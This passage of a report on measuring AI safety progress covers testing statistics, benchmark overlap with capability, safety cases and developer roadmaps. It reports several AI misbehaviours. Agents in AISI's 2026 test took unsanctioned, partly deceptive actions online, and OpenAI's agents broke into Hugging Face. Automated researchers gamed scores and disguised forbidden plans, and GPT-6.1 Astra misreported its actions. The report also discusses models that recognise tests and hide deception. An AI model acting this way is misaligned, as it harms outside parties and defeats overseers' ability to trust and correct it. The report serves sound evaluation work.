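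A good safeguard can fail this test. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 trials. After one failure, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the original claim. She should decide in advance whether to allow extra trials after a failure, because otherwise she can keep testing until the figures happen to look acceptable.

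A more common problem is that the trials are not independent. Suppose the 30,000 trials consist of 300 situations, each worded in 100 ways. If a safeguard that handles one version of a situation usually handles the others, the extra versions add little information. A rough correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of versions and r is the correlation between their results. With m = 100 and r = 0.1, the 30,000 trials are equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 1 in 900. If all the versions of a situation succeed or fail together, the 30,000 trials are equivalent to only 300, and the limit is 1%.

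The trials must also resemble real use. Thirty thousand trials in English without a failure provide little evidence of how well the safeguard works in Thai. A failure rate that sounds low may still be too high for a busy system. At 1 failure in 10,000 requests, a service that handles a million requests a day would have about 100 failures daily.

The same rule applies to time. If serious incidents occur independently at a constant rate, three years without one show only that the rate is below about one a year.

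### AISI's test of July 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) was able to count failures when it gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of those runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, some of them deceptive, and found no evidence that they caused real-world harm.

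Ten out of 122 is about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 14% if the runs were independent. They probably were not, because some agents found and used accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left online. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The real uncertainty is therefore wider than this interval.

The 8% is also an average of very different results. AISI's figures imply the following breakdown:

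| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

A different mix of models would have produced a different overall rate. The other five models had no failures in 44 trials, but this is not strong evidence that they are safe. Even if the runs were independent and the models were all alike, that result would show only that their failure rate is probably below about 7%.

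These figures do not measure how often models in public use behave this way. To learn what the models could do, AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The test shows that the behaviour is possible and that AISI's precautions did not prevent it.

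It also provides information about AISI's own protection. General security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour. AISI says it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reviewed that judgement quickly enough as models improved. One leading indicator that could have shown this before the test is the number of evaluations whose access rules nobody had reviewed since a more capable model arrived. AISI is now adding real-time monitoring of evaluations, which its funders could test with a drill.

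The case is a lagging indicator by HSE's definition, because important controls failed even though AISI found no harm. It was also a near miss, because a human reviewer refused the most dangerous contribution. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

### What the Hugging Face incident can reveal

Earlier that month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

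The incident is a lagging indicator, and it is strong evidence that the controls on that evaluation were inadequate. A second measure is how long a developer takes to discover what its own systems have done, which the dates put at about a week. One incident is not enough to calculate a failure rate, which would require the number of comparable evaluations and some assurance that nobody had missed a similar attack.

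Such an incident also does not show that safety research in general has failed. For a particular programme, it is more useful to ask which step went wrong. Suppose the monitor already existed when an incident like this occurred. Investigators could rerun the agents in a sealed environment, record their activations and see whether the monitor raised an alarm. If it did, but the developer had never installed it, the weakness was adoption. If the developer had installed the monitor but it missed the deception, or staff ignored its warning, the weakness was its effectiveness in use. If the agents had deceived nobody, the monitor was not designed for this kind of incident, and the funder might conclude that she had chosen the wrong threat.

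The investigators should use the version of the monitor that existed before the incident, since a team that knows what happened can easily adjust the monitor to catch it. A successful rerun would cover only one case, but it would be a realistic case that the team had not designed, which is hard to obtain in the laboratory.

### When more reports are good news

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) placed AISI's disclosure in a growing string of similar ones. It would be natural to conclude that models were behaving worse, and they may have been. But the number of reports depends on two things:

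reported incidents = actual incidents × share that somebody detects and reports.

In an invented example, a developer has 40 near misses one year and detects a quarter of them, so it reports 10. The next year it has 24 and detects three-quarters, so it reports 18. Reports have risen by 80% while near misses have fallen by 40%. A funder who judged the monitor programme by the number of reports would wrongly conclude that the second year was worse, and might discourage the developer from looking for near misses.

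Border agencies have long had this problem. The US Border Patrol caught about 1.7 million people crossing illegally in 2000 and about 463,000 in 2010. The number may have fallen because stronger enforcement deterred people, because a recession made crossing less attractive, or because those who crossed changed their tactics. According to the National Academy of Sciences, interpreting the figures requires an estimate of how many people crossed without being caught.

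A developer can estimate how many cases it misses by planting known cases and measuring what share its staff report. If staff report 60% of the planted cases, then 18 reports of real cases suggest about 30 real cases in total, provided the planted cases are as easy to find as the real ones.

Comparing two independent searches can also give an estimate of how many near misses remain undiscovered. Suppose reviewers find 12 near misses and a later search of the logs finds 10, including 6 that the reviewers had already found. The log search found half of the reviewers' cases, so its 10 cases are probably about half of all near misses, which gives an estimated total of 20. The two searches found 16 different cases between them, leaving about 4 undiscovered. This estimate will be too low if both methods tend to miss the same subtle cases.

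AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. Any cases it finds will increase the number of known incidents without any change in current model behaviour, so an evaluator should date each case by when it happened, not when it was found. Comparisons within a single test are more reliable because the same people search all the runs in the same way. The gap between Mythos 5 and the five models with clean records is therefore better evidence of a difference in behaviour than a rise in news reports, although the connected runs make the difference less certain than it appears from the raw numbers.

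## Benchmarks of safety progress and their overlap with capability

Drills and incident records show how well protection works at a particular developer. Researchers usually test safety work earlier and more cheaply on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. A benchmark is a convenient target for a programme because anyone can rerun it and a funder can write the score into a grant before work begins. For example, a funder might ask a team to raise an open model's honesty score from 60 to 80 by month 36.

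However, the score can reach 80 without the team's help. By month 36 the model's developer will probably have released a more capable version, which may score higher because many safety benchmarks also reward knowledge and reasoning. If the new version scores 80 before the team has worked on it, the team can still report that it met the target.

### How Ren and colleagues compared safety with capability

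Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, set out to measure this overlap. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They worked in three steps:

1. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability tests, which covered subjects such as mathematics, common sense and medicine. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
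2. They found the table's first principal component, the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differ most. Each model's value on this component is its capability score. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, for example, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.
3. They scored the same models on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the rank correlation with the capability scores. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

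They did this for 27 base models and 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. The first component accounted for 71% of the variation among the chat models, so a single capability score loses fairly little information. The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. A safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with capability is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

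| Benchmark | What a high score requires | Correlation with capability (chat models) |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on supervising stronger models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
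| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests disguised to get past safety training | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The paper concludes that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. It was hard to predict which ones from their names or purposes. For example, of two measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

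The Brier score works well for comparing two ways of calibrating one model, but across models it mostly measures accuracy. In an invented example, model A is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. Model B is right 95% of the time but always states 99% confidence, so it is overconfident. B still gets a much better Brier score (0.05 against 0.24, where lower is better).

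### When safety improves with scale

A high correlation does not prove that a benchmark measures only capability. The richest developers may build the most capable models and also spend the most on safety training, which would make capability and safety scores rise together. But TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 0.70 with capability among base models, so differences in later safety training are unlikely to be the main explanation for its correlation.

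The low correlations are less certain than the high ones. With 26 independent models, a correlation of 0.81 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.91, while one of 0.33 has an interval of about −0.07 to 0.64. Models from the same family resemble one another, so the true intervals are wider.

A safety property that improves with capability can still lower risk. A model that makes fewer false statements because it knows more will mislead fewer people. But the improvement would have happened anyway (c is close to 1), so a programme that set out to make models more truthful gets credit only for making it happen sooner.

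A higher score on a safety benchmark does not mean that total risk has fallen. As a model becomes more capable, its TruthfulQA score rises, but it also gains more of the dangerous knowledge that WMDP tests for. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist or get worse with scale, rather than those that scale will solve.

### What later studies found

Results from newer models and benchmarks support part of this. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Model rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with rankings on other benchmarks of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative. The main patterns held both for models released before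 October 2024 and for those released after.

BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, asks questions such as whether a man or a woman is strong when the passage does not say. A model may pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result reported in a commercial model's release documents.

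Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, such as refusal of harmful requests, often ranked models differently, a problem that would exist even without any overlap with capability. Whether the benchmarks used another AI model to grade answers was a better predictor of their agreement than whether they were meant to measure the same concept. Weak agreement doesn't make the benchmarks bad, since refusal may consist of several separate behaviours. But a team that can choose its benchmark after seeing the results will often find one that shows improvement.

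*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that a safety benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on how the benchmark is scored. The study tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that take actions with software tools. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell safe records of an agent's behaviour from unsafe ones. Its correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71 when the score averaged accuracy on the two kinds of record, but 0.16 when the score counted only the safe records correctly identified. On the benchmark's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

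Models of similar capability also differed greatly in safety. Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B both answered about 33% of a set of hard science questions correctly. On AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, Claude 3 Haiku had a safety score of 0.81 and Mixtral 8x22B had 0.24. The developers' choices probably explain some of that gap.

AgentHarm has the opposite weakness to TruthfulQA, because it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Among the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score and the second-lowest score on the science questions. It may have refused more often or been less able to complete the harmful tasks.

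Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark and call their analysis exploratory. The correlation of 0.16 had been 0.85 among the first nine models they tested, which shows how easily a small sample can mislead.

### Gain over a baseline of equal capability

The best correction is to run the new method and a simple baseline on the same model. Suppose, with invented figures, that before the monitor programme began, a simple detector caught 70% of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. At the end, the monitor catches 93% at the same false alarm rate, an apparent gain of 23 percentage points. But the old detector catches 85% on the newer models, perhaps because their activations carry a clearer sign of deception. The programme's gain is therefore 8 points, about half of the 15 points that the old detector missed.

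Sometimes no suitable baseline exists, because a developer has changed the size, data and safety training of its model all at once. The evaluator can then estimate what score to expect at each level of capability. In another invented example, the average relationship across 20 reference models is

expected honesty score = 50 + 6 × capability score.

Suppose a developer trains a new model with the programme's method. Its capability score is 4, up from 1 for the previous version, and its honesty score is 78, up from 56. The line for the reference models gives an expected honesty score of 50 + 6 × 4 = 74 at that capability, so only 4 of the 22 points are a gain over models of equal capability. Even those 4 points may be chance if reference models typically fall 5 points above or below the line.

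The same calculation can show progress that isn't visible in the raw score. On a benchmark like WMDP, where safety scores fall as models become more capable, a score that stays level may be progress.

This method is weakest for a programme that has changed the whole field. If every developer adopts the programme's training technique, the reference models become more honest too, and the programme's measured gain falls to zero. The evaluator should therefore use reference models that predate the technique. The capability score also has to cover the right abilities. Wang and colleagues adjusted for two knowledge tests and warn that these leave out planning and tool use.

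Ren and colleagues doubt that asking researchers to correct for capability will work. In earlier research on robustness, people proposed measures that controlled for capability, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks with the control built in, such as the measure of calibration error. Where no such benchmark exists, a funder has more power than a research field because the funder can make controlling for capability a condition of the grant.

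### Four reasons to distrust a good result

A gain over a fair baseline can still be misleading. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gives four reasons in his essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. He contrasts AI with cars, whose crash tests give a fairly good idea of what would happen in a real crash.

The Lance Armstrong problem is named after the cyclist, who seemed unusually clean while he was winning. Investigators later found that he had run a sophisticated doping programme. Similarly, if a developer changes a model's training and then sees less deception, the model may have become more honest or better at hiding its deception. It may also have learned to deceive only when it is unlikely to be caught, which would still be useful if the developer audited enough of its real work.

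An AI system may behave well while people can shut it down and differently once they cannot, and nobody can safely test the second situation. This is called the King Lear problem, after the king whose elder daughters flattered him until he gave them his kingdom.

The lab mice problem is that researchers have to study today's models to learn about later ones with abilities today's models lack. Medical researchers would have a similar problem if they had to learn about humans by experimenting only on mice.

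**The first contact problem.** Methods that work on systems of roughly human ability may fail without warning on systems far beyond it.

The argument rests on analogies, and events have weakened one of them. When Karnofsky wrote, few models deceived their supervisors in ways that researchers could study, but some actions the AI Security Institute recorded in July 2026 were deceptive. The gap between present and future models remains. The monitor programme directly addresses the Lance Armstrong problem, since Karnofsky suggests looking inside models as one way to catch hidden deception. A good result on current models would still leave the other three problems open.

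### Models that recognise tests

The first two problems become more serious if a model can tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in 12 models. It used 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about whether each one came from a test. Li and colleagues chose the questions that worked best for each model.

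The study measures how well models distinguish tests from real use. Its metric is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

This experiment measures whether models can tell tests from real use when asked directly. It does not show that they consider the question without being asked, or that they change their behaviour when they suspect a test. The tests also included more short questions and answers than the real use did, so a model may have recognised the type of task instead.

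Li and colleagues cite experiments on scheming by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. In up to a third of runs in some of these experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggested, unprompted, that it might be being tested. They also cite experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the activations of each of six open models.

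A model's ability to recognise tests could make a programme's results look better than they are. Suppose a model deceives in 10% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, an evaluator will measure a deception rate of 5%. If further training raises recognition to 80%, the measured rate falls to 2%, although the model still deceives in 10% of real cases. The monitor's evaluators should therefore report how well each model can recognise their tests, and plant test cases in ordinary traffic where possible.

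### Anthropic's automated researchers

AI systems can now improve benchmark scores with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a system from Anthropic and its fellows programme in which five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on one alignment failure at a time. The agents read earlier research, propose a training method, try it on a small model for about 30 minutes, and use the score to choose the next method. A run lasts up to 48 hours.

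The ten target failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The scoring deals with several of the weaknesses above. It compares the trained model with the same model before training:

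share of the gap closed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline).

The system combines the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one of them fails to improve. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 40%. The system also rejects methods that clearly reduce scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

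For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and mostly beat the baseline in longer simulated conversations. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

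Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help them.

The comparison was uneven, as the paper acknowledges. The people could not revise the idea they submitted, while the agents learned from every result. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high. Results on the unseen benchmark are therefore better evidence than the agents' winning scores.

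The agents sometimes cheated. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), none of which became a reported result. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan.

Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that people already know how to measure. They did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training, or whether the methods damaged abilities outside the three they checked. Researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and stronger incentives, might have produced better ideas. Given these results, a programme to improve a known benchmark will probably soon have many cheap competitors, which raises c. A programme that discovers an unmeasured failure and builds a good test for it is harder to replace.

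### Research volume when AI does the research

Each of the 1,601 methods came with a short paper, so a funder can no longer judge even the effort behind papers by counting them.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that a large body of automated research could make a dangerous model look safe even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents built on the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes. If people combine their results as if they were independent, each new study will raise confidence more than it should.

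If the errors in any two studies have a correlation of 0.1, the correction for related trials implies that 100 studies are roughly as informative as 9 independent ones, and 1,000 studies are roughly as informative as 10. Producing ten times as much research would therefore add almost nothing. A funder would learn more from a few studies that use different models, methods and reviewers.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this can happen but do not measure how often, and they accept that human research also contains shared errors. Their concern applies most to questions without a clear test, such as whether results on today's models will hold for the next ones. The rejection of the two papers that AI agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues is consistent with this concern.

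Speed is informative when the target is fixed and independent. How long an automated team takes to pass an unseen test, and how much it costs, are fair measures of its efficiency. For anything else, the funder should count findings that an independent check confirms. By that standard, the main result of the Anthropic study is improvement on ten unseen benchmarks, however many methods the agents tried.

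### Is safety work keeping pace?

A safety programme can make progress while the risk grows faster. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI may speed up capability research more than safety research, because safety is harder to measure. Chen and colleagues raise a similar concern, since some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days and may take many long runs to study.

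Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of AI's role in research, and recommend three for comparing safety with capability work:

| Measure | Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Improvement on safety tasks against capability tasks | Most current tests cover software engineering, and real research has vaguer goals |
| Trials of people, AI systems and mixed teams | How much AI helps with each kind of research | Expensive, and human skill varies between trials |
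| Staff surveys | Reported productivity gains in safety and other teams | Researchers may misjudge their own gains |

They also propose recording how a company divides its computing power among research activities. If OpenAI had published such a record with a separate line for superalignment, outsiders could have checked whether it kept its promise of 20%.

All of these measure the capacity to do research, but a safety team that works twice as fast may still be working on the wrong problem. A more direct measure of safety progress would be the time between the first sign of a dangerous ability and the first safeguard that passes an independent test against it. Suppose developers took nine months to build a monitor that caught 90% of one model generation's deceptive answers, and fifteen months to reach 90% for the next. Both monitors would have the same benchmark score, but developers would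 have waited six months longer for the second. An evaluator would need to date the first sign carefully, because better testing can reveal an ability earlier and make the delay look longer.

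## Judging research by the decisions it changes

Some safety research produces tools, such as the monitor, that can stop harm directly. Much of it produces only information, such as a benchmark score, an audit, or a paper showing that a training method fails. Information protects people only if someone makes a better decision because of it. Decision analysts therefore define the *value of information* as the difference between the expected result of the choice someone would make with the information and the expected result of the choice they would make without it.

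### A release decision

In an invented example, a developer has to decide whether to release a model that has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. Releasing the model with the flaw would cost $100 million, while delaying the release would cost $5 million and give the engineers time to fix it. Releasing now would therefore cost 10% of $100 million, or $10 million, on average, so the developer does better to delay. Releasing would be the better choice only if the probability of a flaw were below 5%.

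A safety team then offers a test that catches 80% of flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models. The chance of an alarm is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. After an alarm, the probability of a flaw is 0.08 / 0.17, or 47%, so the developer delays. After a clean result it is 0.02 / 0.83, or 2.4%, so the developer releases. The expected cost is

0.17 × 5 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.85.

The test is worth 5 − 2.85 = 2.15, minus the cost of running it. A perfect test would lead to a delay only when there was a flaw. The average loss would then be 0.5, so the test would be worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5.

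The developer gains because it can usually release at once. But for a funder who cares mainly about damage, this test has made things worse. A developer that always delays never releases a flawed model, whereas one that relies on the test has a 2% chance of doing so. The judgement reverses if the developer would otherwise have released the model untested:

| Without the test | With the test | Expected damage | Value of the test |
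|---|---|---|---|
| Delays | Follows the result | Rises from 0 to 2 | 2.15 |
| Releases | Follows the result | Falls from 10 to 2 | 7.15 |
| Releases | Releases whatever the result | Stays at 10 | 0 |

The safety team could deliver the same test, on time and within budget, in all three cases.

A developer can have good reasons to ignore a test. If the probability of a flaw were 30%, even a clean result would lower it only to just under 9%, so the developer should delay whatever the result, and the test would be worth nothing. The test is also worthless if the probability is below about 0.7%, because the developer should then release even after an alarm. It is worth most, about 3.3, when the probability is 5% and releasing and delaying would be equally good choices without the test.

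The developer may also ignore the test because other people bear the damage. If the public bears nine-tenths of it, the developer loses only 10 from a flawed release. Its expected loss from releasing after an alarm is then 0.47 × 10 = 4.7, slightly less than the loss from a delay, so it releases anyway. Researchers could change this decision by halving the false alarms, which would raise the probability of a flaw after an alarm from 0.47 to 0.64 and the developer's expected loss to 6.4. A regulator could change it by requiring a delay after any alarm.

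Research can also improve a decision by adding an option. Suppose the developer could release the model with the monitor running, which would cost 1 and prevent 80% of the damage from the flaw. The expected cost would be 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3, which is lower than the cost of delaying. If the monitor prevented only 25% of the damage, the expected cost would be 8.5 and the developer should still delay.

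In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model, after internal tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. This is about as clear a case as outsiders get of a safety test preceding a changed decision. It is less clear how much credit the tests deserve, because Sam Altman described the decision as a normal one about a model that would not have been good for users. If OpenAI would have dropped the model anyway once customers complained, the tests prevented only the damage it would have done in the weeks before that.

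### Counting claims in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In its sketches of such arguments, Anthropic notes that a full case could run to hundreds of pages and would ideally conclude with a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

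The argument rests on claims that must all hold. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists four for a model trained by debate, a method that sets AI systems to argue against each other and rewards the winner:

1. Training has come close to the point where neither side can do better by changing its strategy.
2. At that point, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small, stated share of cases.
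3. The share of mistakes stays within a limit while people use the system.
4. Mistakes at that rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

Only the first two claims are about debate as a training method. A team could establish both and the developer could still lack a safety case, because the fourth claim depends on what the system is allowed to do.

A funder can use such a list to measure progress. Before the research starts, she and the developer write down the claims that a release needs and the evidence that would settle each one. Every claim begins as unsupported unless good evidence already exists. At the end, somebody outside the team marks each claim as supported, refuted or still unsupported, and the funder counts the changes. For the monitor programme, with invented entries, the result might be:

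| Claim | Month 0 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|
| The detector catches at least 90% of deceptive answers from the developer's model | Unsupported | Supported, if the model belongs to one of the two families tested |
| Reviewers can read every warning carefully | Unsupported | Refuted, because there are too many false alarms |
| Reviewers stop most of the deception that the detector flags | Unsupported | Unsupported |
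| A model cannot learn to evade the detector | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| No single missed answer can cause unacceptable damage | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The programme has settled two of five claims. The refuted claim counts because, without the refutation, a developer might have believed it and relied on overworked reviewers. The developer can now hire more reviewers, or the team can reduce the false alarms.

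When the case for a model's safety depends on five claims all being true, it matters which claims the research settles as well as how many. If four claims each have a 95% chance of being true and the fifth has a 30% chance, the chance that all five are true is about 24%, assuming they are independent. Raising one of the four stronger claims to 99% increases this only to 25%, while raising the weakest to 60% doubles it to 49%. The funder should therefore record which claims moved as well as how many, and fix the list before the work begins so that a team cannot inflate its count by splitting one easy claim into six.

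The count must also be able to fall, because evidence about one model does not settle the same claim for the next. A developer may have good evidence that one model reports its actions honestly and then find that the next model is worse, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

A model can do damage during training, as the Hugging Face incident showed, but developers usually think of a safety case as something they need before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts.) OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities appear at each level of capability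 and make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear reactor.

The guidelines divide the argument into alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, attack their own test environments to find ways out, and store records of what agents do where nobody can alter them. They should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further training. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover deployment.

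The argument for approving a training run bears more directly on a real decision than most research reports do. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague writes a dissenting report looking for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the run. The company also needs a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new problem undermines the argument.

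Under these rules, the documentation is an output and the time limit for answering an urgent alert is a deadline. The safety claims in the documentation are the part that bears on risk. A funder who wanted to know whether safety research was helping OpenAI would ask which of those claims relied on that research, and whether any reviewer had used the veto. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that by November 2026 it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. Slower releases suggest that the evidence affects release decisions, but they don't show that the evidence is good.

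### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for the roadmap and for Risk Reports, in which the company argues that its models are acceptably safe, and sets rules for external review. The roadmap includes a public log of goals the company has met, moved or dropped, so outsiders can see more of its planning than most laboratories show.

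The table sorts the main goals and statements by kind. Most of the goals have dates, but some consist of little besides the date.

| Kind | Goal or statement | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Decide within six weeks of an internal report whether to set a new goal on data retention | A dated announcement |
| Deadline | Update the public constitution (the document on how Claude should behave) within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version | Two dates |
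| Output | Publish a policy proposal on embedded outside evaluators by 15 December 2026 | The proposal |
| Output | Publish a policy proposal on the pace of AI development, or an explanation for not doing so, by 15 January 2027 | Either document |
| Output | Build a system that investigates some cyber attacks with little or no human help by 1 January 2027 | A working system |
| Output | Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI check them for threats by 1 January 2027 | The records and the checks |
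| Output | Make a strong majority of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027 | The list, part of which is secret |
| Risk claim | The risk of catastrophic sabotage by current models is very low, though not negligible | Tests of whether monitoring would catch sabotage |
| Risk claim | Current protections should withstand persistent misuse and most attempts to steal the models | Attacks by capable outsiders |

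Neither of the risk claims has a date or a number, but the dated goals could be rewritten as risk claims that have both. For example, the goal for central records could become a claim that the checks will find at least 80% of planted sabotage attempts within a day.

The best-designed goal was to develop a method of attacking Anthropic's own safeguards that would do better than its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had met this goal ahead of the January deadline. It compared an automated system with the bounty on eight questions for each of three generations of a filter against biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and equalled it in the other, taking one or two days instead of weeks or months. The bounty provided a baseline that the system could have failed to beat. However,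 the comparison covers only one kind of filter, Anthropic judged its own success, and the findings reduce risk only when engineers use them to repair the filters.

An earlier copy of Anthropic's roadmap has a list of seven goals dated 5 May 2026. By 19 October the company had declared three met or broadly met, retired one and kept three. It had moved the deadline for research into extreme security from May to September, because it thought ordinary security improvements would reduce risk more in the meantime. By the iron triangle's measures, this was a delay of four and a half months, but it was good management if Anthropic was right about the benefits.

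The retired goal, on alignment, included a regular review of a sample of training data. Anthropic stopped the review because it had found nothing that existing checks had missed. That may have been sensible, since a review that never changes a decision has no value, but the review may also have been unable to detect the problems. Planting some bad training examples would have tested this. Since then, Anthropic's only dated goal for alignment has been its promise to keep the constitution up to date, even though it thinks its systems could automate much of AI research as soon as early 2027.

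GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes one firm link between the roadmap and the company's policy, which is that Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals once its models reach the threshold for automated research. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the goals are public but are not commitments, and that Anthropic promises a good argument for safety but decides for itself what counts as one. External review answers the second objection only if reviewers can say that an argument has failed and someone then has to respond.

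### Gates, options and stopping rules

The results of early research should also inform funders' decisions. A *stage gate* is a review at which a project's team must present specified evidence before the project receives money for its next stage. Product developers have used such gates since at least the 1980s. OpenAI now applies the idea to models, requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

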